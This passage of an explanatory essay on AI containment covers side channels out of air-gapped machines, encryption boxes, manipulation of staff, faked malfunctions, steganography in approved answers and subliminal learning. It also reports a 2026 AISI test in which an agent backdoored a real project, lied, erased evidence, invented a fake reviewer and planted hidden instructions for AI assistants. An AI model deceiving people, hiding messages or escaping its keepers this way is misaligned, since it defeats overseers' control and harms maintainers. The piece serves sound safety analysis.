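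Choi and colleagues' channel is the newest in the table and one of the slowest. Their program changes the power settings of devices plugged into a computer's USB ports. A phone charging from the computer can receive 0.2 to 0.25 bits a second through changes in its charging state, and someone watching a USB mouse can read one bit a second. At 0.2 bits a second, a 256-bit key takes about 20 minutes. They also picked up radio signals, but only with an antenna touching the cable. Some combinations of computer and device gave no readable signal. Those that worked could set off notifications on the computer or interrupt the device, so an attacker might have to wait until nobody was there.

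These rates are fast enough to send passwords and short messages, but not a large AI model. At 1,000 bits a second, the fastest rate in the table, sending a model with a trillion eight-bit parameters would take about 250 years. Physical signals could therefore leak information from a box, which counts as an escape in Lampson's tradition, but they wouldn't give an AI a realistic way to copy itself elsewhere.

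### Who would receive the signal

In all these experiments, somebody had arranged for the signal to be received as well as sent. Choi and colleagues assume that an attacker has already put malicious software on the computer and given it administrator rights. They needed their own app to decode the signal on an Android phone, and with an iPhone a person had to watch the charging symbol. The results show what can cross an air gap when the same attacker controls both ends.

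Arguments about boxed AIs often leave out the receiver. A channel's capacity is the rate at which a receiver who knows the code could get information from it. A power line may have a capacity of 1,000 bits a second, but no message arrives if nobody is measuring the current. Whether an AI could escape this way therefore depends on who or what might be listening.

The clearest candidate for a receiver is an accomplice. An employee, a spy or a program planted earlier could agree on a code with the AI, or the AI could learn of the arrangement from material its keepers gave it. The air-gap research would then apply almost directly. But an accomplice who can enter the room may have quicker ways to help, such as carrying out a memory stick.

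Another AI is a more worrying receiver, particularly if it is a copy of the sender. Two copies that reason in the same way may choose the same code without discussing it, as Schroeder de Witt's argument about shared conventions suggests. They may also run on neighbouring machines, each with its own temperature sensors. Signals between them would defeat an attempt to test them separately, although the message would not leave the building unless one copy had a connection the other lacked. In 2026, OpenAI agents in separate test environments used a package service as a message board, which shows that such agents may look for ways to communicate. They found an easy way to do so in software and did not need heat or radio.

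A passer-by is less likely to understand a signal than someone who has arranged to receive it. Many people know Morse code, so a technician could in principle decode a message from a fan, but would first have to suspect that the fan was sending one and was not just faulty. An AI could make the message more obvious, but its keepers would then be more likely to notice it too.

An AI's keepers are the only people it can count on to notice its signals, because they monitor its power use and performance. This makes Bostrom's staged malfunction more plausible than a secret radio broadcast. The malfunction requires no code or accomplice, and it works if the keepers draw the wrong conclusion from what they see.

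As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported an AI system that signalled out of a box through heat, sound, radio or power draw. The escapes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported that year all went through network connections. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that an AI could not use these other channels, because those models had an easier way out and no reason to try anything so slow. An AI agent that can write and run programs would not have to invent the methods, since researchers have already published them.

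### Signals coming into the box

A computer can pick up physical signals as well as give them off. The best-known example is in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002). Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random designs, then repeatedly keeps the ones that score best and varies them. They used it to search for a way to connect ten transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, at 25,000 cycles a second. Each design ran on a real circuit board whose connections the computer could change through programmable switches.

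Oscillators made of transistors rarely arise by chance, so the researchers also gave some credit for a strong output of any kind, even noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced a proper oscillator. Some other circuits had become radio receivers. They scored well without oscillating because the signals they amplified from nearby computers were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, although nobody had supplied one or programmed the algorithm with any information about radio.

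Other circuits also relied on their surroundings. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because the measuring instrument had become part of the circuit. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell concluded that an unconstrained search on physical hardware can exploit any physical property that affects the circuit, including properties the experimenters never thought of.

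This is good evidence that designers cannot list in advance every input a search process might find, but much weaker evidence about a boxed AI. The circuits received radio waves but did not transmit them, and they extracted no information from what they received. The algorithm could also rewire its hardware, which a neural network on an ordinary processor cannot do. Engineers design digital chips to ignore small electrical disturbances, and Bird and Layzell's results depended on relaxing that kind of constraint.

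Staat and colleagues closed part of this gap in 2025 by showing that software alone can turn some ordinary devices into radio receivers. All 14 small computer boards they tested, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone, picked up signals through parts that weren't designed to receive radio. An ordinary development board received 1,000 bits a second without errors from 20 metres away, even without a clear line of sight. Its highest rate was 100,000 bits a second.

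Most earlier methods of sending data into an isolated machine used a sensor it already had. Staat and colleagues list a laser aimed at an indicator light from 25 metres, which carried 18,200 bits a second, and infrared light aimed at a camera from 130 metres, which carried 100 bits a second. Their own radio method needs no such sensor, but it still requires suitable code on the device and somebody outside with a transmitter. They tested small embedded devices, and their results don't show that the large servers that run AI can receive radio this way.

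Receiving signals could help a boxed AI in two ways. The AI could get an acknowledgement that an outgoing message had arrived, which Lampson's file trick included and a one-way signal lacks. It could also learn something about a world its keepers wanted to hide. For example, mains current alternates 50 times a second in Britain and 60 times in the United States, so an AI that could measure it might have a small clue to its location. Stray signals would probably provide little more than clues, but an accomplice with a transmitter could send the AI whole documents.

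### Shielding and its costs

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2012 that the physical security of an oracle AI would be "reasonably easy" to achieve. There are good reasons to think so, since the experiments above show that many channels work only at short range or with particular equipment. Keepers choose the building and the hardware, so they can remove loudspeakers, ban phones and watches, run the fans at a constant speed and keep other computers at a distance.

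A Faraday cage blocks most radio signals in both directions. According to the IEET summary, Bostrom considered physical containment a simple solution but feared that it might have subtle weaknesses and give its builders a false sense of security. Radio is an example of a weakness that many people would not think of until somebody mentioned it. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* lists a method that uses magnetic fields to take data out of a computer even inside a Faraday cage. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through thin metal more easily than radio waves do, though they fade quickly with distance.

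A cage does little against heat or sound, and the power cable has to pass through its wall. To cover every channel in the table, keepers would also need to filter the power supply, insulate against sound and leave empty space around the machine. They could add detectors that raise an alarm when the AI seems to be transmitting, as Bostrom suggested. These would catch strong signals more easily than weak ones, because a guard who does not know the code knows less about what to look for than the receiver does.

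Babcock and colleagues were less confident that developers would take such measures. They noted that technology to block revealing radio emissions exists but is not in common use, and that its users are mainly military. They also thought that an air gap alone imposes significant costs on developers. A shielded room adds to the expense and makes the machine harder to repair and upgrade. The IEET summary reports Bostrom's concern that some sponsors would not accept an AI made less useful by its container.

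These views mostly concern different questions. A determined organisation with a large budget could probably reduce physical signals to a rate that hardly matters, at least against an attacker limited to known methods. An AI company in a hurry is less likely to do so. Shielding a machine's radio emissions would also make little sense while the machine still had a network connection.

### Running the AI under encryption

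In 2010, Christiano proposed using fully homomorphic encryption to make physical signals useless without blocking them. With this method, anyone with the public key can encrypt data and perform any computation on it without decrypting it, but the result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it. Craig Gentry had recently shown that such a scheme exists if a certain mathematical problem is as hard as researchers believe.

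A program is a kind of data, so keepers could encrypt an AI and run it without the computer ever holding a readable version. The computer would still give off heat and radio waves, but these would depend on scrambled numbers that look the same whatever the AI is thinking. Christiano supported this with a proof by contradiction. If the AI could affect the outside world in a way that some feasible computation could detect, an observer could tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program by looking for that effect. Secure encryption prevents anyone without the secret key from telling two encrypted messages apart, so an AI that signalled successfully would have broken the encryption.

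The same property would close the timing channel, because the keepers would have to fix the number of steps in advance. It would also protect against Rowhammer, since the AI could no longer choose which rows of memory the computer opens.

Such a box would be useless if nothing ever came out, so Christiano added a controlled exit. He imagined a dangerous AI, which he named Hal, whose keepers want it to design a "certifiably friendly" AI, one that an automatic test can confirm to be safe:

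- Hal runs in encrypted form and writes its proposed design to an encrypted output.
- The keepers destroy Hal and run the test on the design, still under encryption. They decrypt a single bit, which shows whether the design passed.
- If it failed, they do nothing more. If it passed, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its output.

Readers objected mainly to the test. One commenter thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they learned to build a safe one themselves. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that people could make Hal supply the proof. He agreed that the test was the scheme's weak point, but did not think this counted against the encryption. He said the encryption could also contain an AI that worked on other problems with answers a computer can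 check.

The encryption also has a weak point, the secret key. Whenever the keepers use it, their equipment may leak traces of it as radiation. Christiano thought that a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from these traces if its keepers gave it detailed enough sensor data. This would be a true side channel, with the AI as the eavesdropper. He suggested that a quantum computer could probably prevent the leak. It would be simpler to keep the key on a separate machine and give the AI no recordings made near it.

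The largest obstacle is speed. Christiano called the known schemes very inefficient but expected them to improve. *FHE can't save us* (2024) estimates that the method needs between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much computation as ordinary processing, so an hour's work would take between six weeks and 114 years on the same hardware. It concludes that the method is unlikely to become practical in time to matter and that companies would have little economic reason to adopt it. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) is more hopeful and reports four months spent learning the mathematics and programming needed to build one.

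Encryption of this kind offers a stronger guarantee against physical signals than any cage, because it works even if the keepers do not know which signals are possible. But it protects them only until they decrypt an answer. Christiano acknowledged that if a problem has several correct solutions, an AI can influence its keepers by choosing which one to give them.

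## Manipulating people other than the gatekeeper

The gatekeeper is rarely the only person who deals with a boxed AI. Other people install and repair the machine, read its logs, and pay for it. They may have no authority to release the AI, but it might be able to escape if one of them plugged in a cable or ignored an alarm. The rules of the 2002 experiments excluded such people, so the experiments provide no evidence of how they would behave.

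### Who else has contact with the AI

| Person | Access | A small act that could help the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who reads logs | Records of the AI's operation, often viewed on a networked computer | Opening a file that exploits a flaw in the viewing software, or dismissing an alarm as a bug |
| Repair technician | The hardware, its cables and its power supply | Attaching an outside laptop, or leaving a safeguard off after a repair |
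| Manager | The project's rules, staff and deadlines | Approving an exception to a rule |
| Funder | Reports, demonstrations and the managers' attention | Pressing for quicker results or a more useful system |
| Member of a rival team | None, unless they steal a copy or recruit an insider | Running the copy with fewer precautions |
| Reader of published output | Any text, code or pictures that the project releases | Running the code or passing it on |

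In their slides, Babcock and colleagues call publishing an AI's output "a much bigger risk" than showing it to developers. They give no reasons there, but some are easy to see. Developers know that the text comes from an untrusted AI, and their employer can watch what they do after reading it. A published text may reach millions of people, including some who are unusually trusting or sympathise with the AI. Other AI systems will also read it, and the keepers cannot take it back.

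The slides also suggest that output is safer for people to see if the AI controls it less directly, or if the AI produced it in pursuit of a known goal other than persuasion. For example, a temperature reading from the processor should be safer than the AI's own explanation of why the processor is hot. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues advise against two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence. Above a still higher level, they would handle even log files and performance figures with great care. An engineer who never talks to the AI may therefore still need protection from it.

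### Persuading someone with less authority

An AI can get an engineer's help without asking to be let out, for example by arguing that an alarm is false or that a test needs newer software. Staff will be suspicious of a request for release, but they often want an AI's technical advice.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's paper, describes social engineering as an oracle's fastest way to gain power. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving access or help. According to the paper, a superintelligent oracle would guess each person's weaknesses and tailor its arguments to them. Altruistic people would also be vulnerable, because the AI could offer an end to poverty and disease as easily as a personal reward.

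Those were conjectures, but researchers have since measured how well existing AI systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as targets of persuasion. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political instead.

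The strongest human persuaders in that experiment were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the non-political chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further still. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

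The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The AI's false claims were about as persuasive as its true ones.

Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would matter a great deal in an election, but less to a boxed AI, which may need someone to stay convinced only long enough to change a setting.

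The study is weaker evidence about whether a boxed AI could persuade staff than about politics, because the participants were online survey volunteers with no duty to resist. Changing their minds broke no rule and put nobody's job at risk, and the money they gave away was a bonus from the study. An engineer with clear instructions might be much harder to persuade. It would still be unwise to rely on staff being too sensible to be persuaded, because AI systems already match or beat skilled people at changing minds by text.

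### Faking a malfunction or an identity

An AI can also get people to act without asking them for anything. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, note that the staged malfunction Bostrom described might lead the keepers to disable the containment, at least temporarily.

A fault gives staff a good reason to do things they would normally refuse, without the AI making a request that could arouse suspicion. Staff may bring in an engineer, connect test equipment or switch off safeguards one at a time to see which is causing the trouble. If the fault disappears when a particular safeguard is off, they have what looks like proof that the safeguard is to blame.

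The trick could easily fail. The AI has to predict how its keepers will respond, and they may wipe the machine and start again. They could also require every barrier to stay in place during repairs. But real faults are common in experimental systems, so engineers will learn that a fault is almost never faked. A rule that slows every repair will be hard to maintain if it never exposes a faked fault.

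In July 2026 an AI agent used false identities to seek a small favour from a real person. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether agents could break into a simulated company network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 agents took 17 of these, and a single agent took most of the 17.

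That agent wrongly concluded that it could complete the test by getting malicious code into a real open-source program, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It needed the program's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve one change, so it hid the malicious code beside a working fix for a genuine bug.

A student in Texas noticed the code and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the accusation and rewrote the record of its changes to remove the evidence. It then used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used its first account to thank that user for the independent check. It kept trying for 34 hours. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

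AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor forbidden social engineering. It could not establish to what extent the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI also noted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

The incident is relevant because the agent chose, without instructions, to look for a person whose routine approval would give it what it needed. It provides no evidence that an AI could get out of a sealed box, because the agent used a connection that its testers had given it and did not try to break out of its sandbox. A sealed AI could not open accounts or write to strangers. It could reach only the people who handle its output, and unlike the student, they would know that they were dealing with an AI.

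### Taking advantage of ordinary mistakes

Staff sometimes break an AI's containment without any encouragement from the AI. An engineer may connect the AI's computer to the office network for ten minutes to install an update, then forget to disconnect it. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers may bridge an air gap in this way to get around a technical problem. The AI then only has to notice the connection and use it before someone removes it.

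For example, in the cybersecurity tests where Claude models broke into real organisations, the connection was open because of a human mistake, and no model had persuaded anyone to open it. Anthropic has since counted four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

Organisations can also fail to reconsider a decision that was once reasonable. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and later acknowledged that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A boxed AI could benefit from a similar delay if its keepers designed the precautions for a weaker system.

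Besides waiting for its staff to make mistakes, an AI could make those mistakes more likely. If it often reports that it lacks files or software updates, staff will move things in and out of the box more often, and each transfer is another chance for somebody to skip a step. The reports might all be true, in which case the staff would have no lie to detect.

### Exploiting rivalry and ambition

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also warns that an oracle could play on "rivalries, institutional weaknesses and ethical dilemmas" more skilfully than any person. A manager who fears that a competitor will finish first has a motive to relax the rules. The AI could strengthen that motive by giving better answers whenever its keepers relax a restriction. If one department is responsible for safety and another for results, the AI could give the results department evidence that the safety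 department is wasting time.

Funders may be open to similar pressure even though they never see the machine. They might judge the project by its demonstrations, in which a less restricted AI looks more impressive. Their demands can lead managers to remove safeguards even if the funders don't know which ones.

A project can also become too dependent on its AI to punish it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers an oracle so important to the economy that people dare not turn it off, whatever it does. The AI would still be in its box, but its keepers would have lost their main way to control it. The same could happen on a smaller scale at a company that has promised customers a product based on the oracle's work.

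It may be hard to tell whether an AI has exploited a rivalry, because competing companies already cut corners, and a manager who drops a safeguard to meet a deadline might have done so without the AI's influence. Reducing the pressure to hurry would help in either case, but the people who run the box usually cannot do that alone.

### Containment failure in Barrett and Baum's model

Barrett and Baum's model shows how the human failures could combine with others to cause a global catastrophe from an artificial superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than people in all respects. The model is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show how separate failures can lead to an accident, for example at a nuclear power station.

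Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen, and "containment fails" is one of them. The others are:

- An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Somebody builds an AI that is able to start this process.
- People's attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum use "containment" for anything that stops an AI from gaining enough power to dominate the world, so a box is only one kind of containment. A superintelligence may be uncontained because its developers never used containment or because it escaped. Of the three ways to escape that they list, a gatekeeper who cannot be fooled blocks only the first, which is to persuade or trick the gatekeeper. The other two are to use a means of contact that the designers did not foresee and to feign a malfunction.

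Barrett and Baum's model also includes a rogue member of the research team, a rival team and a misguided governing body, but it puts them in the branch about goals, where an adversary interferes with the attempt to make the AI safe. These people could open a box as easily as they could tamper with goals, so they belong in the containment branch too.

An escape alone does not produce the catastrophe in this model, because all six conditions must hold. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain, so keepers can use the tree to find gaps in their precautions but not to estimate how likely an escape is.

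### A gatekeeper who never makes a mistake

Suppose a gatekeeper reads every message, refuses every request for release and reports anything odd. When the AI's answers start to contain garbled figures, she reports the fault. An engineer finds that it occurs only while a monitoring program is running. He switches the program off, and the answers are correct again.

The manager has promised the funders a demonstration on Friday, so he lets the engineer leave the monitor off until the following week. Meanwhile, a technician copies the error logs to an office laptop with internet access to study them. The AI has put text in the logs that exploits a flaw in the program that displays them, and the laptop is soon running code of the AI's choice.

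Nobody in this story decided to release the AI, and the gatekeeper did her job perfectly. The story therefore shows that a careful gatekeeper is not enough to prevent such an escape. It doesn't show that one is likely, because a lot had to go right for the AI. It had to guess how the staff would react and know of a flaw in software outside its box.

The gaps in this case would have been closed if the gatekeeper had also controlled the repairs, the logs and the cables. But one person cannot supervise all of these day and night, so a whole organisation would have to be as careful as she is.

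Suppose 20 people, including the gatekeeper, have some access to the box, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of doing something that lets the AI out. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the gatekeeper would never let the AI out, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or about 17%. These figures are invented, and a real gatekeeper might face more pressure than the others, but making the gatekeeper more reliable can do little about the risk from the other 19 people.

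### Two-person rules and other safeguards

**Two-person rules.** The usual defence is to let no one do anything dangerous alone. After AISI's report, security specialists warned against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). Two people protect the box best if their failures are independent.

However, two people who rely on the same evidence do not judge independently. A boxed AI that falsifies a log can mislead everyone who reads it. The agent in AISI's test even invented a second reviewer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the student began to doubt his conclusion when both accounts disagreed with him. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment, with help from another copy of Claude. Second reviewers are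 most useful when they make a separate check like this one.

Organisations also tend to reserve two-person rules for important decisions, because doing everything in pairs is slow. In Mickens and colleagues' design, for instance, administrators vote on such decisions. An AI that needs only a cable or a log file may never trigger a vote.

Keepers can separate duties so that the people who talk with the AI cannot touch its hardware and the people who repair it never read its answers. The AI would then have to influence several people in different jobs. But technicians often need to see a system's output to diagnose it. Even if they don't, they need somebody to describe the fault, and an honest gatekeeper may pass on the AI's misleading description.

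*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes resetting the oracle after each run, which would interfere with some long-term plans. The AI could not spend weeks winning an engineer's trust if it forgot him after each run, but it could still make a persuasive technical suggestion in a single session. The paper also warns that the AI may deduce a great deal about its keepers from the questions they ask.

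**Cutting the staff** from 20 to five would reduce the annual risk in the calculation above from 18% to about 5%. This assumes that the remaining five are no more likely to make mistakes, although they would have more work and less time to check it. A smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice something wrong. In AISI's incident, someone with no role in either the test or the project raised the alarm.

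**Automation.** Software can read logs and apply rules without getting tired or being swayed by ambition. The simplest physical barriers are even better. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that an AI without limbs might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not kick down a wall. However, a technician could breach the wall for it, and automated systems need people to install, update and repair them.

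Automation based on AI has another weakness, because the assistant that reads the logs may follow instructions hidden in them. SC Media reports that the agent in AISI's test tried this on another project by the same maintainer. According to The Hacker News, it hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a web page, where a person viewing it would not see them. Replacing an engineer with an AI assistant would remove one person whom a boxed AI might manipulate, but the assistant might obey a message that no human had noticed.

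## Messages hidden in permitted answers

An AI can also hide a message inside an innocent-looking answer that its keepers read and approve. This practice, called steganography, doesn't require faulty software or stray radio waves, because the message leaves through the permitted channel.

### Lampson's bill

The oldest example in the confinement literature is the bill that Lampson's service sends to its customer, with a copy to the service's owner. Suppose the service has read the customer's confidential file, and any amount from $100.00 to $102.55 would look reasonable to the customer. Its choice among those 256 amounts can encode eight bits of the file. The owner, who knows the code, can read those bits from the copy. Lampson thought that strict rules about the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that stopping it completely would take more drastic measures.

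Under Lampson's masking principle, the customer would write the bill instead of the service. Companies that buy with purchase orders already do this, though Lampson admitted that it seems absurd at first. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can turn down the order. Because the service no longer chooses the amount, it can't hide a message in it. But if the service can refuse a job after seeing the data, the refusal could still carry one bit.

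### The prisoners' problem

Lampson's customer has no particular reason to suspect a code. In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, considered a harder case, in which a suspicious official reads every message. A prison is about to lock two accomplices in cells far apart. The warden will let them exchange letters through his agents, as long as he can read everything. He hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners accept because they need to coordinate an escape, but they insist on a way to tell each other's letters from forgeries.

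The prisoners hide their plans in the encryption that protects their letters from forgery. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the simplest version. The warden has a key that can decrypt the letters but can't encrypt new ones. He doesn't know that the sender has two secret keys, which turn the same letter into two different encrypted texts that the warden's key can decrypt. The sender uses the first key to signal a zero and the second to signal a one. The warden finds nothing hidden in the decrypted letter, because the signal is in the choice of key. The other prisoner encrypts the letter again with both keys and sees which version he received.

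Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In this version, each hidden bit doubles a forger's chance of guessing an encrypted text that the prisoners would accept.

He later found more room in digital signatures, numbers that prove who sent a message. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signer has a permanent secret number *u* and picks a fresh random number *r* for each message *m*. The signature consists of two numbers, *x*, which depends on *r*, and *y*, which the signer calculates so that

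*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

This means that both sides leave the same remainder on division by *p* − 1, where *p* is a public prime number. Anyone can check the signature without knowing *u* or *r*. But somebody who knows *u* can solve the equation for *r*, so a signer who has shared *u* with an accomplice can use a secret message in place of the random number *r*. The secret message can be as long as the open one. With the toy values *p* = 23, *u* = 3, *m* = 10, *x* = 17 and *y* = 13, the accomplice finds that *r* is 7, because 3 × 17 + 7 × 13 = 142, which leaves a remainder of 10 on division by 22.

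Simmons first thought of the problem in connection with a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The host of a monitoring system would want to be sure that the system's messages contained only the agreed data. An AI's keepers are in much the same position, because they allow the channel and read everything sent through it, but want to be sure it carries nothing else. Simmons showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel could be as hard as breaking the encryption.

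### How a choice between good answers carries information

The bill, the letters and the signatures all leave the sender a choice that the inspector doesn't care about. If *N* answers are equally acceptable, choosing one can convey log₂ *N* bits to anyone who knows the code.

Ordinary prose offers many choices between words with nearly the same meaning. In the sentence "The engineers should first inspect the large valve near the pump," the writer could replace "first" with "initially", "inspect" with "check", "large" with "big" and "near" with "beside". Four two-way choices give 16 versions, so the sentence can carry four bits. An answer with 25 sentences like this can carry 100 bits, or about 12 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for a password. Each version is true and useful, and differs from the others only in ways that a reader would normally ignore.

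An AI could also hide a message in the order of a list. Ten items whose order doesn't matter can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, which gives nearly 22 bits. Pictures can hold far more, and Babcock and colleagues warned that an AI that outputs images might hide messages in them. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 dots, with three colour values per dot, contains three million values. Changing each value by at most one step would make no visible difference but could carry three million bits, or about 375,000 characters.

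A hidden message does nothing unless somebody decodes it, but a picture that exploits a flaw in the viewing software only has to be opened by an unsuspecting person. Redrawing the picture on a separate machine might remove both the message and the exploit, but that machine would have to open the original first, which would expose it to the exploit.

These figures are upper limits. Writers don't use all 16 versions of the valve sentence equally often, and an AI that did might look odd to someone who counted its words. If people choose one word 90% of the time and its synonym 10%, an AI that keeps to those proportions can send at most about 0.47 bits with each choice, rather than one. A cautious AI therefore needs longer answers to send the same message, but oracles are likely to write a great deal.

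### Who could receive the message

A hidden message, like a signal sent through heat or radio, is useless without a receiver. A receiver is easier to find when the message is in a permitted answer, because people will read and keep the answers anyway. What the sender and receiver must share depends on who the receiver is.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom imagined an oracle that slants its answers towards one sympathetic or vulnerable reader while independent experts search them for hidden messages. The AI and that reader must share something that the experts lack. A code would have to be arranged beforehand, so the reader would already be an accomplice. Private knowledge is more plausible. An AI might learn from a reader's questions that her father died of a certain disease, then use that disease as its example whenever it explains how it could help humanity. The example may move her but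 look ordinary to the experts.

An allusion like this can create sympathy but is a poor way to give instructions. To tell the reader which cable to connect, the AI would have to be clearer, which would make the experts more likely to notice. The experts' task also differs from codebreaking because the answer may contain no code, only a choice of examples that affects one person more than others.

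An ordinary program can decode a hidden message only if it can see the answers and someone has programmed it with the decoding rule. Another AI might work out the rule from knowledge it shares with the sender. Schroeder de Witt thinks this shared knowledge can also determine what the message is about. For example, if both programs can tell which fact about a customer matters most, the sender needs to transmit only the value of that fact. He also argues that they may not need a shared secret key if the permitted messages vary enough. His argument is theoretical and draws on earlier proofs with strong assumptions, so it shows what capable programs might do rather than what existing ones have done.

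An AI could hide messages in its answers for a later copy of itself. Keepers may wipe an AI's memory after each session but store its answers. If they later show those answers to another copy, perhaps to check the work, the answers can serve as a memory. The AI could use them to tell the later copy what the keepers tend to test, for example. Lampson had a similar danger in mind when he required that a confined program be unable to keep information from one call to the next, since it could otherwise collect data from a customer and hand it over when its owner calls.

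The later copy shares the sender's knowledge and habits of reasoning, so it may well guess the code. It still needs access to the old answers and a reason to look for a message in them. It must also want to cooperate, which is likely if both copies pursue the same goal in the outside world, but less so if each cares only about its own score.

### Looking for hidden messages and removing them

The surest defence is to leave the AI no choice in how it answers. Keepers can require a canonical answer, the only one that fixed rules allow. If they ask for the prime factors of a number in ascending order, there is only one correct answer, so the AI can send a hidden message only by giving a wrong answer or none. Ordinary software can also sort lists alphabetically and round figures, replacing whatever order or final digits the AI chose.

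Canonical answers suit only some questions. An explanation of a disease or a design for an engine has many good versions, and people would want to ask an oracle questions like these. Keepers can also limit the number of bits in each answer, though this makes the answers somewhat less useful.

A third party could instead rewrite each answer before anyone else sees it. Rewording the valve sentence destroys a code that depends on the choice between "large" and "big". But the rewriter has to preserve the meaning, and with it any code that depends on the meaning. If two valves would work equally well and the AI recommends the first, a faithful rewrite will too. The rewriter also becomes another person for the AI to influence. Using an AI to rewrite the answers avoids that problem, but if it is a copy of the boxed AI, it may recognise the message and pass it on.

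Keepers could also put the same question to several copies running independently and compare their answers. Differences alone would be weak evidence of a hidden message, because language models normally pick their words partly at random. Babcock and colleagues propose making runs repeatable by drawing all such randomness from an explicit seed, a starting number, but a run with the same seed would also reproduce any hidden message.

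A better experiment keeps the question and the seed the same and changes only a secret that should not affect the answer. If the AI words its answer differently when a customer's diagnosis changes, the diagnosis may be leaking. This test could have exposed Lampson's dishonest service. It works less well on an AI that wants to send out its own plans, because the keepers cannot swap out plans they don't know. Several copies may also hide the same message in the same way, and then their answers will match exactly.

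Failing to find a message is weak evidence that there isn't one. Good encryption makes a message look like random noise, so hidden bits can resemble the ordinary variation in an AI's wording. Suppose the keepers think there is a 50% chance that an archive contains a message, and their search would detect one 10% of the time. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 47%. But an inspector who tries enough codes will eventually find a "message" even in an innocent text.

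A more active inspector could pretend to be the receiver and see whether the AI responds. Schroeder de Witt points out that this test fails if the agents can prove their identity to one another, as Simmons's prisoners could.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait to another model trained on its output, even when that output seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Unlike the receivers in the cases above, the second model does not decode anything.

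Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment, in which the trait was a fondness for owls. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure with other animals:

- The researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
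- They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
- They train a second copy, the student, on the remaining replies. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
- They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies before training and in up to 50.4% after training on 10,000 replies from a wolf-loving teacher. The figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers tested the model without the opening instruction used in training, which told it that it was Qwen. The best results also depended on the settings of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model.

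Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student had the same initialisation, the internal numbers a model has before training, but not when their initialisations were independent. Training changes these numbers in small steps, each of which brings the model's output closer to the examples. The researchers also argued mathematically that if teacher and student start with the same numbers, then under suitable conditions a step towards the teacher's output, even on an unrelated task, also moves the student's numbers towards the teacher's. The student therefore becomes more like the teacher in other ways too.

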